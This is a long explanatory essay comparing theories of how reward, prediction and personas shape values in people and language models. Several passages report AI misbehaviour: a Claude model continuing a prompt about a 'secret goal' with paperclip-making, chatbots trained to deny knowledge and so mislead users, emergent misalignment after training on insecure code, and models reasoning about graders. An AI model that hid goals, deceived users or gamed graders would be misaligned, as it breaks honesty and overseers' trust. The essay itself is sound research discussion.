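In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) starts from a tension in how theorists describe reward. It is supposed to be both a simple innate signal that corrects value estimates and the thing an agent ultimately wants. Nothing in people seems to be both. If people ultimately want innate signals for food and sex, then love and science are only ways of triggering those signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. If people's reward is instead the achievement of learned goals, such as proving a theorem, it is unclear what guided them when they learned those goals.

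De Font-Reaulx answers that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to estimate and increase this quantity. He compares this to vision, where signals from the retina correct a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. An artificial reward would then be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

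The mathematical results for temporal-difference learning mostly still hold after this change. In simple settings with a separate estimate for each situation, the learner still arrives at correct estimates of long-run basic value if the signal is right on average about the basic value of each step. A systematically wrong signal prevents this. For example, if a learner's basic value depended on healthy eating but its signal tracked sugar, its estimates would never become correct, no matter how many meals it ate.

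Both Turner and de Font-Reaulx deny that people seek the reward signal, but they disagree about what people seek instead. De Font-Reaulx holds that all motivation aims at one quantity, while Pope and Turner hold that a person has many ends and may have no common measure for them. De Font-Reaulx's account better explains why someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories. No reward or punishment has taken place, so a strict version of shard theory has trouble explaining why the desire weakened, unless the label activated a different shard. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, raises a related problem, finding that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but that the theory does not address top-down influences on learning.

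Basic value is hard to identify because De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He says that it need not correspond to anything in the world, and imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness and whose psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy. This makes the proposal hard to refute by looking at what people pursue. The proposal also requires a mind that can ask where a signal came from and discount it. But in the policy-gradient rule above, an undeserved reward changes the connections exactly as much as a deserved one of the same size.

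### Miller's argument from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory, and that studies of twins and adopted children contradict it. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis that pooled studies of more than 14 million twin pairs found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and says that moral values, religious values and tastes in food are heritable too. Growing up in the same home usually makes much less difference. The heritability of intelligence rises with age, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few simple rewards and experience did the rest, heritability should fall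 as people grow up.

Byrnes accepts the twin studies and thinks they fit well with the idea that people learn values through reward. People inherit different reward circuits. A child with strict parents learns what works around them, then as an adult moves house, changes jobs, makes new friends and gradually settles into whatever suits their own circuits. On this account, parental influence should fade and genetic influence grow, as Miller says they do.

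Byrnes adds that parents have less control over a child's rewards than it seems. They might praise obedience a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child might not enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiance satisfying could get that reward 3,000 times a day, each time for the defiant thought itself. Byrnes does not know what kind of innate circuit would make defiance satisfying, so his reply leaves that part unexplained.

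Turner noted instead that mathematical ability is heritable although evolution had little reason to build it in. Genes might affect this ability by changing how quickly certain brain areas learn, without encoding any mathematics. The same could be true of political attitudes. Heritability figures are evidence against the idea that everyone starts with the same few rewards, but they cannot show whether a gene acts on a value directly or on the process of learning it.

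Some animal behaviour is harder for Pope and Turner to explain. A first-time mother may start to groom and protect her young immediately after birth, without ever having been rewarded for it. The salt-deprived rats approach a cue they had learned to avoid. Both cases suggest that the state of the body can change what an animal wants before any new reward arrives. This fits Byrnes's innate overrides better than a theory in which values come only from past rewards.

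### Whether shards add anything

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked what shard theory predicts beyond what people already knew about neural networks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had one network to choose moves and a value network to estimate who would win. Developers could train the first with something close to predictive learning and the second on the sparse reward of winning or losing. Shard theory seems to replace the value network with a set of shards, but value networks already respond differently in different contexts, so calling their parts shards may add nothing.

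Millidge interprets the theory more specifically, as a claim that training produces fairly separate circuits, each of which promotes some behaviour that earned reward in the past. Training might instead produce one big circuit in which every reward slightly changes everything, or a network that does most of its sorting when it interprets a situation and has no separate circuits for behaviours. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by looking inside networks. When Millidge wrote, the evidence was mixed. Inception V1, an image-recognition network, had tightly intertwined circuits, while researchers had found more independent ones in language models. Hardly anyone had examined large networks trained with policy gradients, to which the theory applies most directly.

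The theory also restricts which values can exist, since each one needs a history of reward. For example, Pope and Turner say it could not explain people becoming timid around sunflowers, because no ordinary sequence of rewards would produce that. One reader replied that sunflowers might remind people of calm places in nature, and that a shard for such places could make them timid. If a plausible history is that easy to invent, the restriction rules out little until someone controls the rewards and predicts the result in advance.

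A 2023 study of a maze-solving network provides some early evidence. Other researchers had rewarded the network for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Turner and his collaborators found that its choice depended partly on how close the cheese was. They also found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a set of activations arranged like a map of the maze. The researchers could often send the network towards a different location by changing the activations in these channels.

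The same reward had thus produced two tendencies, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner, and the situation affected which one the network followed. Pope and Turner expected roughly this. However, the researchers did not vary the network's reward history to see whether they could predict its goals. Information about the cheese was spread redundantly across many channels rather than contained in one neat circuit for that value, and the edits gave only partial control. The network was also small and had no pretraining, so the study could not test how reward acts on concepts that a system learned by prediction.

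### Values that push out other values

Only some shards involve planning. A taste for sweets may have no effect until sweets are in view, but a concern for health can keep a person away from the sweet shop. The taste then goes unrewarded and loses influence. Udell gives the example of a student who dislikes their own egotistical streak and turns down a prestigious law school because going there would reward that streak. The student's other values, with help from the world model, have changed which rewards the student will get.

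The same process could remove values that people would rather keep. Suppose that a value's influence on decisions is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its strength, and that ambition and compassion both start with a strength of 0, so each has half the influence. If ambition leads to plans that earn more reward and its strength rises to 3, while compassion arises only face to face and stays at 0, compassion's share falls to about 5%, even though nothing weakened it. An AI that cared about people only in certain contexts might similarly come to reason in ways that disregard them.

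Udell hopes that bargaining would prevent this. Capable shards might settle on a common policy that satisfies each shard in the situations where that shard applies, which he compares to philosophers looking for a moral principle that matches all their intuitions. But he expects that shards that can plan will get around those that can't, so bargaining would mainly protect values that already influence plans, and values that work like reflexes would remain at risk.

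### The same reward, different values

Suppose a friend praises a writer's essay. The pleasure strengthens an interest in approval if the writer is thinking about the friend's good opinion at that moment, or an interest in clear writing if the writer is thinking about a paragraph that finally came out clearly.

The policy-gradient rule gives the same result in a very simple network. Suppose two robots each decide whether to act based on two internal signals, one for "there is trash here" and one for "this will earn reward". Each signal is either 0 or 1, and its connection to the decision starts at 0, so both robots act half the time. Each robot picks up trash and gets a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 1. In the first robot only the trash signal was on, so its connection rises to 0.5 and the reward connection stays at 0. In the second robot both signals were on, so both connections rise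 to 0.5. If someone then offers each robot a reward in a room with no trash, the standard logistic formula for turning the total into a probability gives a 50% chance that the first robot acts and a 62% chance that the second does, even though both had performed the same action for the same reward.

Two language models can write correct programs and get the same score from an automatic grader, even if one was reasoning about what the user needs and the other about what the grader will check. Pope and Turner's view implies that the first model should come to care somewhat more about users and the second somewhat more about graders, at least if that reasoning helped produce the programs. Byrnes would expect further training to pull both models towards whatever best predicts the score. According to shard theory, the difference could last, because a model's early values affect what it thinks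 about, and therefore which thoughts later rewards strengthen.

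## The view that prediction supplies most values and reward only selects among them

Byrnes and the shard theorists trace a person's values back to reward. Beren Millidge, who draws on both, gives reward a smaller role. Nobody has an innate receptor for justice, but most people can say what justice is because they learned it from parents, stories and arguments. In Millidge's account, such values are concepts in a person's world model, learned by predicting language and other people's behaviour, and innate drives only loosely constrain them. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

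### From hunger to "should"

Millidge accepts that reward trains habits in the ordinary way and that it dominates when someone is hungry, thirsty or without shelter. But most people in rich countries meet these needs easily, so bodily rewards are very weak for much of the day and give little guidance on choices such as how to spend a free Saturday.

At such times, Millidge thinks, people fall back on their world model to work out what a person in their position *should* do, and then act on it. The world model can supply this because it has learned to predict what other people do and approve of. Someone who grew up among people who visit their parents on Sundays will expect a good son or daughter to visit. Millidge compares this to prompting a language model. The person starts from a description, such as "being honest", and the world model fills in a plan that fits it. Millidge thinks this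 is why social roles influence people so strongly in comfortable times and lose that influence when they threaten basic needs.

The dopamine system gets input from the cortex as well as from the body, so a judgement made in the cortex can also act as a reward. The thought "that was the honest thing to do" may be slightly rewarding, and over time it trains a habit of thinking honestly. Praise and blame help train such habits, as do words like "good" and "right", which already have positive value. These habits can outlast the beliefs behind them. For example, someone who has left a political movement may still judge people the way the movement taught them to.

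This view explains some things that are hard to explain with a pure reward theory. People often don't know what they want out of life, and they sometimes change their values after reading a book, without any reward or punishment.

### How value spreads between neighbouring concepts

People have feelings about things for which they have never been rewarded, so the brain's value estimate has to generalize. Millidge explains this generalization by the geometry of the world model. Artificial networks represent concepts as points in a high-dimensional space, where concepts that occur in similar contexts tend to lie close together. He thinks the cortex does something similar. A value estimate learned over such a space gives similar values to neighbouring points.

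Suppose the space has two dimensions and the value estimate is the first coordinate. A woman is keen on a shorter working week, which sits at (0.9, 0.1) and so has a value of 0.9. Nuclear power sits at (0.1, 0.9), with a value of 0.1, because she has hardly thought about it. She then spends years hearing the same people argue for both. Predicting what they will say is easier if the two concepts have similar representations, so predictive learning gradually moves nuclear power to (0.7, 0.3). Its value is now 0.7, although she has received no reward for supporting it and the rule that turns positions into values has not changed.

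Millidge thinks this is why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions are correlated, and why propaganda can work by repetition alone. Any system that keeps learning by prediction and gets only sparse reward would have the same weakness, because it must rely on generalization for most of its judgements. He doubts this is always a mistake, because agreeing with one's group is often more useful than working everything out from first principles.

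Political bundles could have other causes. The woman may want her friends' approval, or she may reasonably trust people who have been right before. Unlike these explanations, Millidge's implies that repetition should shift her feelings even when it comes from people she has no wish to please.

He saw a similar pattern in early versions of ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI's raters had ever scored such songs, and suggested that the model had generalized from a broader association between one party and "good". This was a guess, because OpenAI's rating data were confidential.

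### Learning values from other people

Millidge says that people acquire most of their values by imitation, but doesn't explain how someone comes to want a thing because others want it. Rigoli and Lennon review psychological experiments on this question in *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025). They distinguish ends from means and ask how culture gives people new ends.

Values can be learned through conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. Rats that had learned to associate a visual cue with sugar water would press a lever just to see the cue, even after a drug that causes sickness had put them off the sugar water. People can also learn this way by watching others. Children who watched other children see a cue and then get a reward were later more likely to do things that produced the cue. Rigoli and Lennon think myths,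 rumours and tales such as *Little Red Riding Hood* teach values in the same way.

People may also adopt a goal without seeing anyone receive an innate reward. Rigoli and Lennon call this imitative incentive learning. In one experiment, giving children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer did not affect their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. When they returned to a task of their own, the discs improved their performance. According to Rigoli and Lennon, the children inferred that the others wanted the discs and came to want them too. But the children might also have guessed that the discs were useful, or liked having what the others had.

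Reward plays a larger role in this theory than in Millidge's. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, peasants had more bargaining power, and some historians think they came to want freedom. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that new rewards and punishments change a society's values, while imitation slows the change because most people still hold the old values.

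A person who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like the haircut itself, or may only want to be admired. The difference matters here because, if they only want admiration, the haircut is a means and the value behind it is status.

### Whether the innate drives ever fall silent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, supports Millidge's project but disputes its starting point. He argues that people had to reproduce as well as eat, so evolution probably gave them drives such as seeking status, which eating enough does not turn off. Kulveit also doubts that the world model is neutral between goals, because reward has influenced what it learned.

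Byrnes makes a similar objection. A person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress their friends, and Byrnes puts this in the same category as eating when hungry. In *Social drives 1* he counts dozens of innate rewards. In 2025 he added a general rule that a person wants to do something only if it has regularly come a second or so before an innate reward, or if they are consciously doing it for the sake of something else, like going upstairs to get a sweater. People enjoy being liked without thinking about what they will gain from it, so by this rule being liked must trigger an innate reward. The argument depends on this rule, and imitative incentive learning would be an exception to it if children can come to want something for its own sake just by watching others.

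Millidge grants that gaining status is directly rewarding. However, people usually gain it by living up to the values of those around them, so the same drive might lead someone to become a monk in one society and a merchant in another. He also grants that goals affect what a person pays attention to, and so what the world model learns from, but maintains that most of the learning comes from prediction.

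Byrnes's own example brings the two positions closer together. He thinks his social drives and circumstances led him to see integrity as good, and that he is now at least somewhat motivated to act with integrity even when he is certain nobody will find out.

Kulveit also worries that the values people put into words may be the ones that spread best, rather than those they care about most. A person's compassion, for example, might end up as an effort to recruit others to a movement. Millidge replies that this is not necessarily bad, since any goal that comes from outside has to rely on some motivation the person already has.

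The claim that the reward signal stops is the weakest step in Millidge's argument, and he gave up much of it in these exchanges. His claim that learned concepts determine what a drive makes people pursue still holds. It may matter more for language models, which have no hunger or evolved desire for status. Byrnes said he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected powerful AI to come from language models with reward training.

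### From simulators to personas

A language model that has only been pretrained has never received a reward, yet it has learned how saints, swindlers and customer service agents write. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that such a model is not an agent with a goal. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern people with all sorts of goals and also govern rocks. The blogger Scott Alexander's *janus simulators* repeats janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model was continuing the text it was given, and an intelligent reply fit only the second text.

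Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of the AI company Anthropic, apply this idea to fine-tuned chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say the idea is not original to them. A persona is a consistent character that a language model learns from text and can write as. Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by having it continue a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, the chatbot's behaviour depends largely on what this character is like.

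After pretraining, the Assistant could still be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each fine-tuning example is evidence about its character, making characters who would have given that answer more probable and others less so. This narrows the range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far narrows it further. To predict what the chatbot will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

If this is right, reward only determines which answers the model gets as evidence about the Assistant, without creating goals or attaching value to them. Example answers written by people would serve the same purpose.

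Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers have found a direction in this activity that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The same direction exists before fine-tuning, when it represents helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in the activity of pretrained models as in fine-tuned ones. However, Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may simply recognize concepts left over from pretraining more easily than new ones.

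They also describe an experiment in which someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard goal of rogue AIs in discussions of AI takeover. Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from pretraining text. But the answer is not evidence that Claude was pursuing a secret goal, because the opening line already implied that it had one.

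### What the persona selection model leaves open

Under the persona selection model, fine-tuning can still teach new skills, such as the format for calling a software tool. The Assistant can also vary between conversations, and the model can break character. For instance, a chatbot asked to repeat one word many times may start producing text that resembles its pretraining data.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a chatbot pursues. One possibility is that the model runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and all the goals belong to the characters. The opposite possibility is that the model is an alien creature with its own goals, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Between these, fine-tuning might produce a simple mechanism that switches characters. For example, if developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the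 2024 Olympics, it might learn to write as a character who knows about them and lies. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the chatbot would mislead its users even though none of its characters was lying.

One experiment suggests that fine-tuning affects more than how the Assistant speaks. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the user was reporting the toss. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically gave heads and tails about even odds. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same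 kind of bias in openly available models. In one family, OLMo 3, the bias appeared after training on preferences between pairs of answers, but a parallel version trained for longer reasoning never showed it. These results could mean that the Assistant's preferences influence what the model writes for other characters, or that the model has acquired preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues expect fine-tuning to reuse personas because that is an easy way to fit the training data, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, so reward can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Much more reward training might therefore make personas a worse guide to a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues did not notice this happening in 2025, when developers scaled up fine-tuning substantially.

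In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario predicted that heavy reward training would distort the existing character rather than replace it. For example, the Assistant might still be described as "honest", but anything that helped it finish its tasks would come to count as honest. Kulveit commented that the theory is a poor fit for models with extensive character training. People also draw on evidence about who they are, but they can reflect on it and change, which is hard to describe as choosing from a fixed set of personalities.

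### What the view predicts for fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects a character, a little of it should shift many traits at once, because traits that go together in people also go together in text. Marks and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that there is often a regular relationship between how frequently a trained persona appears in new subject areas and how frequently it appears in the area used for training.

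One reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, the theory's defenders could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless programmer. Marks replied that the training examples rarely look like ordinary carelessness, and that the theory only requires malice to become more likely than before. The objection still has some force, because the prediction depends on a judgement about which people write such code, and the experimenters already knew the result when they made that judgement.

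The selection view gives a firmer prediction about training without reward: if fine-tuning selects a character, example answers should change the model's apparent values as readily as scores do, and plain statements about what the Assistant is like might too. By contrast, Byrnes's account, applied strictly, implies that imitation fine-tuning should not change a model's values.

The values a system learns should also depend more on what an answer implies about its writer than on the answer's score. Suppose developers want a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. It could falsely say that it has no instructions, or it could say that it can't discuss them. A scorer that checks only for leaks would reward both answers equally, but the persona selection model predicts that training on the denial would make the chatbot more willing to lie about other things.

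The last prediction is that pretraining text limits which characters are available. Fiction has many murderous computers and few that are comfortable being switched off or running as thousands of copies. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding stories about admirable AIs, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts a desired persona into the pretraining text. The limit may not be strict, since fine-tuning might extend an existing character or create a new one. Another reader gave the example of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that drew some users into unhealthy attachments, and doubted that any character in its pretraining text had behaved quite like that.

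## The view that motivation is itself a kind of prediction

Byrnes, the shard theorists and Millidge disagree about how much reward does, but they all treat it as something other than prediction. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark think motivation is itself a kind of prediction. In their view, a thirsty person drinks because the person's brain predicts a body with enough water, and drinking makes that prediction come true. If they are right, nothing has to attach value to the concepts in a world model, because a person's values are already among the predictions.

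### Changing the prediction or changing the world

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive. Higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the errors. The brain can remove an error by correcting the prediction, as in ordinary perception and learning, or by acting to make the prediction correct. Active inference is the theory that organisms act to make their predictions come true, and it treats a preference as one of those predictions.

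Clark describes the desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is already drinking it. The prediction is false, so it produces prediction errors, which the person removes by drinking. Similarly, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand around the glass, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

The brain could also drop the prediction and accept that the hand is empty. According to the theory, the choice depends on precision, the brain's confidence in a prediction or in the evidence against it. Some researchers think dopamine signals this confidence. In the simplest case, the brain's belief is an average weighted by precision. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is at the glass, 10 cm away, while sensory evidence indicates that it has not moved. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the sensory evidence has a precision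 of 1, the brain believes the hand has moved 9 cm, and reflexes move the arm to remove the large mismatch with the senses. With the precisions reversed, the brain believes the hand has moved 1 cm, so the mismatch is small and the arm barely moves.

The modest version of this view is that the cortex learns by predicting its input and correcting its errors. Byrnes, a critic, considers this uncontroversial in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). The philosopher Colin Klein, another critic, agrees that limited predictive models of early vision and of movement succeed. The strong version is that motivation needs nothing besides prediction. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), Clark argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, and in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".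 Evidence for the modest version gives little support to the strong one, since a cortex that learns by prediction could still get its goals from separate reward circuits.

### Turning rewards into predictions

In information theory, the surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely outcomes have high surprise whether or not anyone feels surprised. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that an organism can compute. Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were minimizing free energy.

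A simple formula connects surprise with reward. Give each outcome a preferred probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

preferred probability = e^reward ÷ constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

surprise = log(constant) − reward

and averaging over the outcomes an action might have gives

expected surprise = log(constant) − expected reward

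The constant is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected surprise also has the highest expected reward.

Suppose juice has a reward of 2 and no juice has a reward of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the constant is 8.39 and the preferred probabilities are 0.88 for juice and 0.12 for no juice. Their surprises are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, just as the rewards do. If pressing a lever brings juice 90% of the time and waiting brings it 20% of the time, pressing has a higher expected reward (1.8 versus 0.4) and a lower expected surprise (0.33 versus 1.73). An animal that minimizes expected surprise under these preferences will press the lever.

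*Active inference* (2019) compares active inference with reinforcement learning and calls the distinction between them false in one sense, because a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference and vice versa. An observer who sees only an animal's choices therefore cannot tell whether its brain contains a reward signal or a preferred prediction.

Active inference programs usually minimize a slightly different quantity, the expected free energy. When the agent can see everything relevant, this measures how far the distribution of outcomes it expects is from the distribution it prefers. A gamble that gives juice 88% of the time matches the preferences above exactly and scores 0, whereas guaranteed juice scores 0.13, which is worse. An agent that maximizes reward would take the guaranteed juice. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues,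 2020) proved that the two kinds of agent agree in the limit where preferences become extremely sharp. If all rewards in the example are multiplied by 5, the preferred probability of juice rises to 0.99995, and the active inference agent also chooses guaranteed juice over the gamble.

Even in that limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximize reward only when the agent plans a single step. For longer plans, it counts every sequence of actions that could follow a step, including sequences the agent would have no reason to choose later. A more recent version assumes that the agent will also choose well at later steps, and Da Costa and colleagues proved that this version maximizes reward over any finite number of steps.

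### The value of information

Usually an agent cannot see everything relevant. Expected free energy then includes a term for information, and one way to write it is

expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose juice is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and a note tells the agent which box holds it. Reading the note has an expected information gain of log 2, or about 0.69, so it counts the same as 0.69 units of reward.

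A planner that only maximizes reward would also read the note if doing so helped it get the juice. The extra term gives credit even for information the agent may never use. An agent with no preferences among outcomes will go wherever it expects to learn most, which resembles curiosity. The term does not determine what else the agent should want, so the preferences still have to include the juice.

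### The dark-room problem

An organism that only aims to avoid surprise should, it seems, find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, pointed out that surprise depends on how one interprets events. A spectator who expects football but sees the players running round the edge of the pitch can decide that it is an athletics meeting and stop being surprised. If organisms can adopt any interpretation, the principle that they avoid surprise seems true by definition. If they only register raw sensory data, without interpreting it, they should head for the nearest dark room.

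Friston replied that surprise is always relative to a model, which evolution, development and learning have shaped. Darkness has a surprise of 0.01 for a cave animal whose model gives it a probability of 0.99, but 4.6 for a person whose model gives it a probability of 0.01, so the person will leave. Dark-room creatures can therefore exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, as some cave animals do. Friston said that this tautology was deliberate and compared it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. Clark accepted much of this but thought the theory might be too accommodating. He left open the empirical question of how much of the human mind the principle explains and how much depends on accidents of history.

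Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that, on this view, hunger can't explain why a person would leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. They quote Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut and predicting that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, then any behaviour can be explained the same way. People dance, for example, because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" explains nothing if it can account for whatever a person happens to do.

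Van de Cruys and colleagues replied that organisms need optimistic predictions. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so the organism keeps looking for food. Some predictions have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues consider the theory testable because once researchers specify an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, its behaviour must follow from minimizing error over the long run.

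In their reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues relied more on information gain. Leaving the dark room raises prediction error for a while but lets the organism predict better later. They conceded that this approach may not explain the details of why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters, and they described the free energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. Beren Millidge's later theory of human values gives bodily reward a role of its own.

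In response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" would satisfy every bodily expectation, yet most people would still want to leave. Proponents could reply that people also expect to see friends and go on hikes, but these are optimistic predictions, and which predictions count as optimistic depends on what someone wants. For an ascetic, an optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. Information gain does not easily explain why someone replays a favourite song they know by heart, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes the trip they always wanted.

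Even some sympathetic writers reject the word "optimism". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that sought out dark rooms would also fulfill its expectations, though those expectations would not be optimistic.

Friston's reply solves the original puzzle, since a creature with suitable expectations would leave the room. But these expectations play the same role as the innate rewards in Byrnes's account, and someone still has to list them. The strong claim simplifies the account only if the learning process that produces ordinary predictions can also produce and maintain the preferred ones.

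### Wanting and expecting at the same time

People often expect things they don't want. Sun and Firestone give the example of someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and so brings less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, this expectation should instead make the person drink more, and the friends, once told of it, should help it come true.

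Proponents could answer that the person actually predicts something else, perhaps "I'll drink too much or I'll find a way to stop myself". Sun and Firestone think this answer implies that people are implausibly ignorant of their own predictions. It also does not easily explain why someone who expects their candidate to lose an election is not moved to campaign for the opponent.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that this view has a problem with precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to evidence. More weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence against it, so a prediction weighted heavily enough to cause action cannot also track the facts. A single state cannot represent both that someone's hand is at their side and that they want it to be on the mug. The standard reply is that the brain turns down the signals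 from a moving limb until the movement is complete, but when something disturbs a reach partway through, people see the change and correct for it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but they doubt that this is true of every level.

Critics of this view also cite disorders in which what people want doesn't match what they expect. People with an addiction may feel a strong urge to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel compelled to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are suggestive but not conclusive, because a defender could say that people with an addiction still strongly expect to take the drug, even if they don't expect to enjoy it.

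In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues that the available solutions to the dark-room problem either fail to account for the evidence or are too hard to compute. He thinks the free energy principle might escape this objection, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of real organisms. He also notes that natural selection requires organisms to reproduce as well as stay alive, and that the principle does little to explain reproduction. Still, he allows that real brains and bodies might implement motivation in many ways that are consistent with the principle.

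### Why repeated failure does not erase a preference

An ordinary prediction that keeps failing gets corrected. If a preference is just another prediction, a person who goes hungry for months should learn to expect hunger, and then have less reason to look for food.

Suppose someone's expectations about food are as strong as if they had seen 88 days with enough to eat and 12 days of hunger, which gives the same probabilities as in the juice example, 0.88 and 0.12. After a famine of 100 hungry days, the person updates by counting. The totals are now 88 fed days and 112 hungry ones, so the probability of being fed has fallen to 0.44 and the probability of hunger has risen to 0.56. If these probabilities were also their preferences, the person would now prefer to be hungry.

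One solution is to make the prediction impossible to revise. This is plausible for blood sugar, since evolution could fix the expected level, but many preferences have to change. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains how Klein later turned this into a dilemma. To make a thirsty person drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, because otherwise the person could conclude that they don't drink when thirsty. But if the person learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once.

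Adding exceptions does not work well either. The prediction would have to mention contaminated water, religious fasts, hunger strikes and many other cases. Sun and Firestone ask how the exceptions could get into a prediction that nothing can revise, especially since nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the prediction would only describe behavior after the fact instead of explaining it.

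Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the brain learns how much precision to give each prediction and when to act instead of updating. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may find out that she isn't very good at it and lower her expectations. Her goal then turns into a belief, which shows that some goals do respond to evidence. But another child might conclude that she is bad at maths and want to be good at it more than ever. To explain both children, the theory needs a rule for when failure lowers an expectation and when it doesn't, and that rule would explain much of what other theories explain by desire.

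### Storing preferences separately

Most current programs avoid the problem by keeping preferences separate from other predictions. Junker and colleagues distinguish an older theory, which relies on optimistic predictions that resist change, from a newer one that Friston and others introduced in 2015. In the newer theory, the agent compares the outcomes it expects from each plan with the outcomes it prefers. A program typically stores what it has learned about the world in two tables, A and B, and its preferences in a third, C. The program updates A and B from experience, but C either has its own update rule or stays fixed.

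Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue and lives where everything is blue. It explores and correctly learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. In the famine example, the counts in A and B would come to predict hunger while C kept food at 0.88, so the person would expect to be hungry and still look for food.

This solution gives up most of the strong claim. Philosophers call a theory Humean, after David Hume, if it holds that action requires both beliefs and desires and that neither reduces to the other. Junker and colleagues argue that table C functions as a desire, because it guides the choice of plans and doesn't have to match the world. Proponents call its contents "prior beliefs", but in this literature a belief is any probability distribution, whatever its role. According to Junker and colleagues, theorists can't explain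 everything about motivation with only one kind of mental state.

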